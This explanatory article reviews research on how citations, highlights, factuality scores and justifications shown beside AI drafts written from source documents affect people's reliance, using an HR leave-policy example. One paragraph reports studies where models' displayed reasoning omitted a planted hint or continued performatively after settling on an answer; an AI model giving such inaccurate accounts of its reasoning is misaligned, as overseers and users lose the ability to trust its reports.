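# How explanations affect whether people accept or check AI text written from source documents

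## What does it mean to rely on text that an AI has written from a document?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write new text. People often use one to write from a document. Someone might give it a contract and ask for a summary, or a company might connect it to its internal policies and have it draft replies to staff. This is called grounded generation, because the text should be based on a source, known as the grounding document. When the system first looks up the documents it will use, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The draft usually goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. Many products now show something beside the draft to help with that decision, such as a link to the source or an accuracy score. Researchers have run many experiments to find out whether these additions lead people to check the draft or only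 make them readier to accept it.

An injured employee who has just applied for short-term disability leave might ask the human resources (HR) department how long it lasts. A model would draft a reply from the company's policy document, and an HR staff member would see the draft next to the policy and have to send it, edit it or reject it. The question comes from *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team mostly at IBM. The paper includes three example replies that models wrote from the policy. In the first, the leave lasts 26 weeks within a one-year period, provided that the employee's manager approves. The second reads "You get 13 weeks as an exemption due service." In the third, the leave lasts one month and is renewable every four months.

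Ashktorab and colleagues class all three replies as hallucinations because none matches the policy, though they do not print the policy's actual term. The 13-week reply is clumsy English, but each reply addresses the question and gives a definite figure of the kind found in leave policies. The wording does not reveal the error, so the staff member can find it only by checking the policy. This need not take long, because the HR documents in the team's experiment averaged 555 words, which take two or three minutes to read.

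### Hallucination, faithfulness and truth

A hallucination is generated content that the grounding document does not support. It may contradict the document or add to it. Suppose the policy sets a limit of 20 weeks and doesn't mention managers. The 26-week reply then contains both kinds of hallucination, since the figure contradicts the policy and the manager's approval is an addition. A reader can catch a contradiction by finding the sentence it conflicts with, but must read the whole document to conclude that nothing in it supports an addition.

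Faithfulness is how far a text keeps to what its grounding document supports, which is different from whether the text is true. If the company does require a manager's signature, but under a rule in some other document, the line about approval is true but unfaithful. If the policy is out of date and the company has since cut the leave to 16 weeks, a draft promising 20 weeks is faithful but false. A staff member who checks the draft only against the policy would remove the true line about approval and send the false figure.

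Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, built a test of whether a source supports a statement. Given a statement *s* and a source passage *P*, a rater judges whether it would be correct to say "According to *P*, *s*". The test doesn't assess whether *P* itself is reliable, which the researchers leave to other measures. A fragment must first be expanded into a full statement, so "13 weeks" becomes "short-term disability leave lasts 13 weeks". This helps when a hallucinated reply borrows wording from the document that has nothing to do with the question, a problem Ashktorab and colleagues note. If "13 weeks" appeared in the policy only in a rule about something else, the expanded statement would still fail. Raters can disagree, for example, about whether a policy that grants "six months" supports a reply of "26 weeks". Rashkin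 and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how much arithmetic and background knowledge they bring to such judgments, though their trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement.

Other research uses the term "hallucination" more loosely. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 evaluations, published between 2019 and 2024, in which people judged text for hallucinations. Most compared the output with the source text. Seven papers compared it with outside knowledge, eleven didn't make clear what they compared it with, and five didn't define hallucination. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

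### Explanations that support an answer

An explanation is anything shown with an output to support it or help a user judge it. The leave reply could come with a justification, which is a few sentences on why the answer is right, or a citation, which is a marker or link from the claim to a section of the policy. It could also come with a passage highlight, which colours the part of the policy said to support the reply, or a factuality score, which is an automatic estimate of how likely a phrase or sentence is to be correct or supported.

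None of these has to describe how the model arrived at "26 weeks". Much of the older work on explainable AI tried to do that, for example by marking the words that had influenced a classifier's decision. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu distinguish such accounts of a model's workings from explanations meant for verification, which can help because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. They take an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which an AI system states whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the system only answers "yes", the user has to solve the maze to check, but if it also draws a line through the maze, she only has to follow it. A highlight on the right paragraph of a leave policy could help in the same way, even if the model didn't use that paragraph to produce its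 figure. But Passi and colleagues also warn that explanations of every type can make people accept more wrong output.

### Reliance, and how to count it

A person relies on an AI's output when they use it in their own decision or text. A staff member who sends a draft written by an AI relies on it, whatever she thinks of the model. The basic classification sorts cases by both what she does with the draft and whether the draft was right.

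| | Staff member accepts the draft | Staff member rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Draft is wrong or unsupported | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (on her own judgment) |

Overreliance is using output that is wrong or unsupported by the source document, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right and supported. These definitions work for drafts that a person accepts or rejects whole, but not for drafts that the person edits, since those are neither fully accepted nor fully rejected.

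Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time uses an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system in one of the rare cases where it errs. This counts as overreliance in the table, yet following the system was plainly sensible. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the system can be expected to do better than the user. Passi and colleagues prefer this definition for generative AI, whose output is often partly right and often has no agreed correct answer. The objection is weaker for text written from a document, because the staff member has the policy on screen and can usually check the draft against it instead of relying on the model's record. It still has some force, because reading the policy for every draft may take up the time the drafts were supposed to save.

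A different trouble with the table is that it ignores what the person would have answered alone. Suppose the staff member already knows that the limit is 20 weeks, and the draft also gives 20 weeks. She sends it, and the table records appropriate reliance, although the draft changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wish. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and they compute two ratios:

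Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was first wrong, the AI was right and the user ended right ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was first right, the AI was wrong and the user ended right ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong

In a made-up example, a staff member answers 100 yes-or-no questions about leave, sees the model's answer to each, and may then change her own. Initially, both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 10. On another 25, she is wrong and the model is right. She switches to the right answer on 15 of these, so her RAIR is 15/25, or 0.60. On the remaining 15, she is right and the model is wrong. She keeps her answer on 12 of these, so her RSR is 12/15, or 0.80. If she leaves the 60 matching answers unchanged, she finishes with 50 + 15 + 12 =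 77 right, compared with 65 on her own and 75 for the model.

A colleague with the same knowledge who copies every answer from the model would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and would score 75. Another who ignores the model would have a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, and would score 65. Each looks perfect on one ratio without having told good advice from bad. The simpler count that follows the table also makes the first staff member look worse. The model was wrong 25 times and she ended up wrong on 13 of those, an overreliance rate of 52%, but on ten of the 13 she was already wrong before she saw the model's answer.

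Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the simpler count, ten used Schemmer's approach and two used a third scheme, so papers that report "overreliance" may be measuring different quantities. In Schemmer's approach, people answer first, which is a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes users think before they accept a suggestion. Schemmer and colleagues concede that this step may itself reduce overreliance or tie people to their first answer. The ratios also assume that each answer is either right or wrong, which fits a yes-or-no question better than a paragraph.

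### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". This is easier than recording what people do with each piece of advice, but their answers may not match their behavior. A staff member with a long queue may send drafts from a model she distrusts, and one who trusts the model in general may still reject a draft that looks odd.

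In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations changed how people used an AI's advice but barely changed how much they said they trusted it. The analysis covered 199 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Half of the advice was wrong by design. One group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. RAIR was 38.87% in that group and 29.59% in the group without highlights, a difference right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). RSR hardly differed (69.45% with highlights and 71.87% without). Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without, so someone who saw only the questionnaire results would have concluded that the highlights had no effect. The task was hard, and people working alone were right only about 55% of the time,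 so the size of the effect may not carry over to checking a reply against a policy.

In that experiment, people who trusted the classifier more had a slightly higher RAIR and a slightly lower RSR, meaning that they took slightly more of both the good advice and the bad. This is a deeper problem for trust ratings than a weak correlation would be, because even a rating that perfectly predicted how often someone accepts drafts would not show whether she accepts the right ones.

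*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports only a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". When someone has a policy to check against, a low trust rating may accompany the care that a designer would want.

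### How often current models still add unsupported content

Models still produce text that their source documents don't support. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some were trap questions about people or details that the documents did not contain, so any specific answer had to be a fabrication. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, and strong models typically did so for 5 to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested at that length fabricated answers to more than 10%.

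A model that was good at finding facts could still fabricate answers. In one set of runs at the shorter length, Qwen3 235B-A22B got 89% of all questions right but fabricated answers to about 23% of the trap questions, while GLM 4.5 got 97% right and fabricated answers to under 2% of the traps.

Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and his test included no closed models, so it gives no rate for the leading commercial systems. The test's scoring has the advantage of not relying on another model's judgement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes the company Vectara's public ranking of models by hallucination rate, reports that automatic judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Roig's percentages apply only to trap questions, and everything he tested was far longer than a 555-word HR policy, so the rate for such a policy could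 well be lower. However, the trap questions closely resemble an employee's question about something the policy leaves out.

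## What kinds of explanation can accompany the text, and how is each one made?

An HR system could show the 26-week reply with a prose justification, the model's reasoning steps, a citation, a verbatim quotation, a passage highlight or a factuality score. Only some of the methods that produce these explanations compare the draft with the policy. Suppose the policy's section on length of leave contains two sentences: "Short-term disability leave lasts up to 20 weeks. Parental leave lasts up to 26 weeks within a one-year period." As before, the policy doesn't mention managers. The draft reads "26 weeks within one year period. Your manager has to approve the application." The model took the figure from the parental leave rule and made up the approval requirement.

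### Justifications and displayed reasoning

A justification is easy to produce because the same model can write it. The developer adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "explain why your answer is correct", and the model continues after its answer. It generates each word based on the text so far, which by then includes "26 weeks". It might write, "The section on length of leave allows up to 26 weeks within a one-year period." Almost every word of that has a counterpart in the policy, but it leaves out "parental". For the approval, the model might add that managers normally sign off on long absences, which sounds reasonable but has no basis in the document. This procedure never compares the draft with the policy, so the staff member has to do that herself, and she now has more sentences to check.

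For displayed reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, and the interface shows some or all of them. These steps can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards, but they may still misdescribe how the model reached it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises tests in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. It also cites work that found "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps producing steps long after it has settled on an answer. Reasoning tends to be more faithful to the process when the model needs it to solve the problem, and a model probably doesn't need it to look up one limit in a short policy.

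The steps may still help someone check the draft. The staff member can see the mix-up if a step reads "the section gives 26 weeks for parental leave", but a step that reads "the section gives 26 weeks" only restates the draft's claim.

### Citations written with the draft or added afterwards

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with supporting evidence. In-line citations, which directly follow a claim, appeared in 62% of them. The evidence cited was usually a whole document (43%) or a paragraph (40%), and only 12% of the papers used single sentences. Citing a whole document is useful when a system has searched thousands of them, but a staff member who already has the one relevant policy open needs a citation to a section or sentence within it.

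A model can write citations as it drafts. The developer numbers the passages in the prompt and includes a few sample answers with citations, and the model then generates the citation markers as part of its text. Alternatively, the model writes the draft first, and a second step splits it into statements, compares each one with the available passages and attaches the best match. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B for all but one of the methods. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during generation scored 94% for correctness but found 27% of the citations in the reference answers. Citing afterwards scored 75% and found 74%.

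Two annotators in the same study looked for citations that were invented or pointed outside the dataset's reference sources. They found such citations in 41% of outputs when the model cited as it wrote and in 37% when it cited afterwards. Those averages include set-ups where the model had no retrieved documents, so they probably overstate the problem for a draft based on a given policy. Supplying retrieved documents improved the citations more than the choice of approach did.

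A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the cited passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites something that fits. They call the opposite "citation faithfulness", which is different from a text's faithfulness to its source. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked citation faithfulness. More recently, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven lacked it on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, which did no better than the model they came from. Khan and Bhuyan ran all their tests on free Kaggle hardware, which limited the size of the models they could use.

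A link to the 20-week sentence would expose the error even if it were post-rationalized, as would a highlight on the right paragraph. But when a draft is hallucinated, a step that looks for the closest match may attach the rule on parental leave, because its wording is nearly the same as the draft's. A staff member who clicks through and skims will find "26 weeks within a one-year period" and may take the reply as confirmed.

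### Entailment models

A better matching step asks whether a passage supports the statement. An entailment model takes two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. Either the premise supports the hypothesis, or it contradicts it, or it does neither, in which case the label is neutral. With the policy as the premise and the draft as the hypothesis, a model that works as intended would give these labels:

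| Statement from the draft | Policy sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term disability leave lasts 26 weeks within a one-year period | The 20-week rule | Contradicted |
| Short-term disability leave lasts 26 weeks within a one-year period | The rule on parental leave | Neutral |
| A manager has to approve the application | Either rule | Neutral |

The result depends on what text the system compares. The draft never names the kind of leave, so if the system gives the model only the fragment "26 weeks within one year period" and the rule on parental leave, the model could well label the fragment supported. The system has to expand the fragment first, as in the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness, which is that no single passage entails a claim that rests on several passages at once.

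VeriCite, Qian and colleagues' system, uses entailment to remove claims as well as to cite them. The model first writes an answer with citations, and the system discards every statement that the cited passages don't entail. It then asks the model to answer again from each useful passage separately, runs the same check on these answers and attaches the passage number to each statement that passes. Finally, the model merges the remaining statements from both rounds into one text and keeps their citations. On the leave question, the first check should remove both claims in the draft, and the second round should produce the 20-week limit. No entailment check follows the merge, so the system relies on instructing the model not to change the meaning. Qian and colleagues report better citations with no loss of accuracy on five open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

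### Quotations that a program can compare word for word

If the system has to quote the policy, an ordinary text search can check whether the quotation is real, without a language model or any judgement about meaning. "Short-term disability leave lasts up to 26 weeks" appears nowhere in the policy, so the search finds no match and the system can block the draft.

Strict matching also rejects accurate quotations that differ from the source only by a curly quotation mark or an extra space. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well models back up clinical claims with quotations, therefore allows two looser kinds of match. One ignores differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and list markers. The other accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the same section in their original order. It disregards pieces shorter than ten characters and requires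 at least two longer ones.

A false statement can easily satisfy the rule for ellipses. "Short-term disability leave lasts up to … 26 weeks within a one-year period" would pass because both pieces are long enough, come from the source and are in the right order, but it joins the subject of one rule in the source to the limit of another. A careful reader would check what the ellipsis leaves out, and an interface could show the missing words by default.

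A quotation that matches the source exactly can also mislead. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) extracts figures from financial documents and requires the model to support each one with a quotation. If the system can't find the full quotation, it searches for only the number in it. The paper warns that this matching stops invented numbers but not "phantom metrics", where the model attaches a real number to a made-up measure, so it adds a second check on the measure's name. The 26-week draft contains a similar error. The number 26 appears in the policy, so a search for it would succeed.

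Models also differ in how exactly they copy. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 80% of GPT-5.4's and 42% of Mistral Small 4's. GPT-5.4 often used ellipses, and its figure rose to 93% under a looser matching rule. In a sample of 100 unmatched excerpts that the researchers labelled by hand, only 19 contained fabricated text, while 44 were fair paraphrases and 37 differed only in formatting.

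### The trade-off between quoting and paraphrasing

A system could avoid new wording altogether. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers by selecting passages from those papers. On the leave question, such a system would return the 20-week sentence, which is a complete answer. But an employee whose leave began on 2 March may ask when she has to be back. No sentence in the policy contains that date, so someone has to add 20 weeks to get 20 July.

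Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what readers gain and lose as a text moves away from the words of its sources. They define five points by how the text relates to the quotations behind it:

- an extractive output consists only of source snippets
- a quoted answer joins verbatim quotations with a few words of its own
- a paraphrased answer carries exactly the same information as its quotations in other words
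- an entailed answer may leave things out or draw a conclusion, but adds nothing that the quotations don't imply
- an abstractive answer may contain further claims with no citation

For the quoted version, GPT-4 wrote each answer ten times, and the team kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. GPT-4 then rewrote that text into paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, so they all started from the same evidence. Thirty-one crowdworkers judged answers to 480 questions, and the team timed them as they decided whether the citations supported a sentence.

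Rewording alone added more than 40% to the time it took to check the quoted answers. Answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, with citations added afterwards by a Google tool, took the longest to check, about three times as long as the quoted answers. The share of fully supported sentences also fell as the text became more abstractive. But readers found the freer answers much more useful, rating them up to 200% higher than plain snippets. For a question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer strung together nine sentences, including one about putting a drop of blood on a test strip, while the entailed version gave the advice in a short paragraph.

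The usefulness ratings don't measure accuracy, since the crowdworkers weren't required to check the facts and often lacked the knowledge to do so. The systems also date from 2024, and newer models may write better paraphrases. But better writing doesn't remove a cause of the extra time, which is that the reader has to judge whether the paraphrase means the same thing as the source. With a quotation, she only has to make sure that it isn't out of context.

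Worledge and colleagues score citations on precision and coverage. A citation is precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. A sentence is covered only if its sources support every claim in it. For example, if a draft says "Short-term disability leave lasts up to 20 weeks if your manager approves" and cites the 20-week rule, the citation is precise, but the sentence is not covered because the condition about manager approval is hallucinated.

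### Highlights computed from similarity

The system that Ashktorab and colleagues tested used embeddings to highlight passages. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The system compared the draft's embedding with that of each passage in the HR document and coloured the passage according to how similar the two were.

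The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *u* and *v* is

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the draft was (3, 4), the 20-week rule (4, 3) and the rule on parental leave (5, 12). The draft's similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, to the 20-week rule and 63/65, or about 0.97, to the rule on parental leave. A sentence about hotel bookings at (4, −3) would score 0 against the draft. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same formula with embeddings of 384 numbers and treats a sentence and a passage as connected when they score at least 0.4.

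With such a cut-off, the system would highlight both rules on leave. It might also highlight a sentence such as "Employees apply for short-term disability leave through the benefits portal", which is on the right subject but doesn't say how long the leave lasts. The formula doesn't compare 26 with 20 or check whether a passage answers the question. One participant in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues complained that the highlighting nearly always missed the part of the document that contained the answer. A hallucinated draft makes this worse, because the system then looks for text that resembles a wrong answer.

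*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether embeddings could identify hallucinated answers. Embeddings worked on artificial hallucinations, but on answers that real models had written, detectors set to catch a guaranteed share of the hallucinations also wrongly flagged 88% of the sound answers in one benchmark, 100% in another and 50% in a third. Plausible errors stay close to the source in meaning, so no cut-off separates them well from correct text. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its benchmarks use older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but its explanation fits the leave example, where the wrong figure barely changes what the sentence is about.

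### Tracing a selected phrase back to the source

Most citations and highlights apply to a whole sentence, but the reader may doubt only one detail in it. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the reader selects a phrase in the draft and the system finds the words in the source that support it. In a set of human-annotated news summaries, the source text supporting a single fact averaged 128 characters, compared with 231 for a whole sentence.

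The system first rewrites the selected phrase as a statement that stands on its own. If the staff member marks "26 weeks", it would produce something like "Short-term disability leave lasts 26 weeks within a one-year period." It then searches for support. It can prompt a language model to copy out the supporting words, then look them up in the source, allowing for small differences. If the lookup fails, it tries again up to five times, then falls back on any citation that came with the draft or, if there is none, on all the source documents. Alternatively, it can compare the model's internal representations of words in the draft with those of words in the source, again by cosine similarity. This works only with models whose internals are open to inspection.

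Hirsch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. No readers took part, and GPT-4o divided the texts into single facts to imitate what a reader might select. An automatic entailment measure then judged whether the source text shown supported each fact:

| Source text shown | Content words to read (summaries) | Facts supported (summaries) | Content words to read (answers) | Facts supported (answers) |
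|---|---|---|---|---|
| All source documents | 1,682 | 84.5% | 4,637 | 71.0% |
| Words found by prompting | 32 | 49.7% | 38 | 65.4% |
| Words found from internal representations | 28 | 13.1% | 25 | 18.0% |

Prompting cut the amount of reading to a tiny fraction, but the words it selected supported only half of the facts in the summaries. When the researchers judged 20 summaries and 20 answers, they found that the selected words supported 39.0% of the facts in the summaries and 59.5% in the answers. A common fault was that the selected words left out the topic. In a summary about a Supreme Court nominee, for example, the method found the issues at his hearing but not the words "Supreme Court".

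In the leave policy, that fault could hide the error. If the system highlights "up to 26 weeks within a one-year period" and leaves "Parental leave" uncoloured, the reader sees an exact match for the draft. The made-up approval has no supporting words to find, so the model may copy out the nearest sentence about applications instead. The lookup would accept that sentence because it appears in the source. The system therefore needs a way to report that it found no support.

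### Factuality scores

A factuality score can come from comparing the text with its source. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), researchers told participants that the score compared parts of the response with the source, and that a high score meant the response was likely to be correct. They showed it in three designs, each at two levels of detail. The score's strengths and weaknesses depend on the comparison method. For example, an entailment model could mark "26 weeks" as contradicted, while a similarity measure would probably give it a high score.

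Other scores don't use the source at all and rely on how the model came to write the words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave "26" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1, the system could score the figure at 0.9. It could also calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

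The sum runs over the possible words. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47 bits, and an even split between two words gives 1 bit. A low value means one word was much more likely than the others, and in this case that word is wrong. Developers may also be unable to calculate entropy because commercial services don't always give access to the probabilities, as Ashktorab and colleagues note.

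A system can get around that by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, assumes that a model answers consistently when it has learned the relevant facts. If ten attempts produced different answers, such as 26 weeks, 13 weeks and one month, the disagreement would be a good reason to check the policy. But if the model makes the same mistake about the parental leave rule nine times out of ten, the wrong figure gets a high score.

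*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) reports results for SelfCheckGPT on biographies that GPT-3 had written from memory. SelfCheckGPT caught about 92% of the sentences with errors, and about 84% of the sentences it flagged did contain one. The 84% is only about 11 percentage points better than flagging every sentence would achieve, since 73% of all the sentences had errors.

### Explaining a detected hallucination

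Readers can't tell from a low score what is wrong. The system that Haskins and Adams built, also called KEA Explain, tries to explain this in prose. Unlike an ordinary justification, its explanation starts from a comparison with the source. A language model first turns the draft and the source into sets of three-part facts, such as "short-term disability leave – lasts – 26 weeks". The system matches these by similarity and calculates how alike the two sets are as networks of linked facts. If the result falls below a cut-off, it looks for pairs of facts that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as 26 weeks of leave in the draft and 20 weeks in the policy. It then works out which fact would have to replace which, and a language model writes this up as an explanation.

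That procedure suits contradictions better than additions. The policy has nothing similar to "Manager – has to approve – application", so there is no pair to explain, and the explanation could leave out the made-up approval.

Haskins and Adams had 20 of the explanations rated for detail, completeness, accuracy and trustworthiness on a five-point scale. All 20 were for news summaries that people had already judged inconsistent with the source article. The average rating was 4.85 for the worst summaries, 4.15 for the middle group and 3.15 for those with the slightest errors, and detail ratings fell the most. The paper doesn't report the size of each group or who rated the explanations, so the trend is only suggestive. The trend does fit the method, which has fewer conflicting pairs to work with when the error is subtle.

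A single explanation can mix good and bad criticism. In one published example, a summary said that the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, when the article reported a broken wrist after he punched a locker. The explanation correctly identifies this error, but it also faults the summary for missing "a more nuanced connection" between a cricket ground and the England team, which is too vague to check.

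The 20 examples also leave out false alarms. On the full set of 1,600 summaries, only about 28% of those the system flagged were inconsistent with their article. For the rest, the language model would have had to explain an error that the human raters had not found. The similarity cut-off was 0.15 on this set and 0.5 on another set of summaries from the same news collection, each chosen because it gave the best results on that set. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore have counted as sound in this set and as a hallucination in the other.

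## How do people use AI drafts when they write from a document?

The leave question comes from a company that wanted a language model to answer its employees' HR questions. Training the model requires example conversations based on the company's policies. Two people can write these by playing the employee and the HR agent, but that is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to have a model draft the agent's replies and one person correct them, but any hallucination that person misses ends up in the training data. Ashktorab and colleagues ran an experiment on this task to see what people do with the drafts and whether interface changes make them more careful.

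The researchers recruited 34 employees through the company's internal chat channels. About a quarter worked in HR, and the rest included managers, software engineers and researchers. Each person did eight tasks in about half an hour. In each task, they saw a policy document, a conversation that ended with an employee's question, a drafted reply, and a box for their final answer. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the AI might be wrong and told them to check it against the document. The drafts came from Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 Google model that is far weaker than current ones, and from a version of it fine-tuned for conversations like these. Two of the researchers chose the eight conversations from 302, four with a sound draft and four with a hallucinated one.

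Each participant had one of three aids, which appeared in half of their tasks:

- write first: the participant answered the question alone, then saw the draft next to their own answer and could submit either one or a mixture
- read first: the policy appeared on its own before the question and the draft
- highlights: the interface coloured the sentences in the policy that were closest in meaning to the draft

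The team describes all three as cognitive forcing functions, but only the first two delay the user. The highlights are an explanation that participants could ignore.

### Better answers with sound drafts, for unclear reasons

Three of the researchers agreed on a model answer for each question, and four of the researchers then scored participants' answers out of 6, using six yes-or-no questions. Two asked whether the answer contained information from the document and whether it contained any from outside it. The others covered accuracy, completeness, and whether the answer addressed the question. A seventh, unscored question asked whether the participant appeared to have used any of the draft.

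Answers averaged 5.77 when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was hallucinated. Participants used 92% of the sound drafts and only 13% of the hallucinated ones, so people who had the policy in front of them and a warning to check it mostly told good drafts from bad. Their opinion of the drafts was also about right. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they rated how often the drafts were accurate at 4.4 on average, and half the drafts were wrong.

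People's use of hallucinated drafts does not fully explain the drop in quality. Of the 136 answers to questions with hallucinated drafts, about 18 (13%) used the draft. Even if all 18 had scored zero, the other 118 would have averaged only about 5.0, given the overall mean of 4.34. People who ignored a hallucinated draft therefore still wrote worse answers, on average, than people who had a sound one. They may have lacked a usable starting point, or their questions may have been harder.

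The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same four questions always came with the hallucinated drafts. The model answers printed in the paper suggest that the questions did differ in difficulty. One employee asked how many days of maternity leave she would get, and the correct reply was that the agent didn't know and she should speak to her manager. Another wrote that they wanted to "take off partial of the day with the justification", and the researchers had to guess what this meant before answering. By contrast, a question from the other group asked whether a flexible work schedule affects vacation, where the answer is yes and the policy gives the reason.

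This pattern is likely whenever researchers collect errors that a model made by itself, since models tend to go wrong on questions that the document answers badly or not at all. These errors are more realistic than ones researchers write themselves, but a fair comparison needs a sound draft and a hallucinated draft for the same question, shown to different people. The 13% has the same weakness. It describes four drafts by an old model, and a more fluent model might make errors that are harder to spot.

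### None of the aids clearly helped

Neither writing first, reading first nor the highlights significantly reduced the damage from hallucinated drafts or made people less likely to use them. Showing any aid came closest to having a general effect on quality, but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.079). The paper still lists among its contributions that the aids improved overall quality.

The experiment was small and could only have detected a very large effect, so concluding that the aids don't work would also be wrong. People used a hallucinated draft roughly 18 times, or about three times in each of six situations (three aids, each shown or not shown). An aid that halved such use in one situation would have prevented only one or two cases.

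In one significant result about the aids, people's use of the drafts, sound and hallucinated together, changed differently depending on which aid the interface showed or withheld (p = 0.008). Ashktorab and colleagues trace this to the write-first group. On tasks where these participants didn't have to write first, they used 61% of the drafts, while the highlights group used 42% on tasks without highlights. The team suggests that people who found it tiring to write their own answers compensated by relying more on the AI when they could, and warns designers about this side effect.

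The data do not fully support that explanation. The chart's caption describes the gap between 61% and 42% as significant, but its p-value is 0.09. The two figures also come from different groups of people, who may have differed from the start. And if half the drafts in those tasks were sound, perfect judgement would have produced a rate of 50%, so the highlights and write-first groups were about equally far from it.

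Participants' comments are perhaps more useful to a designer. One person in the write-first group liked being able to confirm their own result, while another said that editing is always easier than starting from scratch and that they could have checked the draft against the document faster. Reading first gave one participant time to pause, but another objected to seeing the same document again on the next page. One participant with highlights liked being able to read the relevant text "without reading the entire article", but another found that the highlights nearly always missed the answer. If both were describing the same highlights, the first may have skipped the sentence that contained the answer.

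### How wrong text gets into an edited answer

One of the hallucinated drafts concerned hotel bookings for a private trip. It read "Yes of course you may use [Corporate Credit Card]!", but under the travel policy the employee has to use a personal card. The researchers found that people who used hallucinated drafts did so in five ways, and they illustrate each with an answer to this question:

| What the participant did with the draft | What the employee would read |
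|---|---|
| Copied it exactly | Yes, you may use the corporate card |
| Copied it and made a small edit | Yes, you may use the corporate card that the company gave you |
| Copied it and removed something | The same reply without "of course" |
| Copied it and appended the correct answer | Yes, you may use the corporate card. Book with the hotel or through the company's travel system, using your personal card |
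| Copied it and added other text from the policy | Yes, you may use the corporate card. Please review the travel policies |

The error remains in all five answers. Someone reviewing them later might take the small edits as evidence that a person had checked them, though the edits changed only the wording. The appended answer is the strangest, because the participant had found the right rule, or already knew it, and still left the wrong sentence in front of it. The employee would receive two conflicting instructions, with the wrong but more welcome one first.

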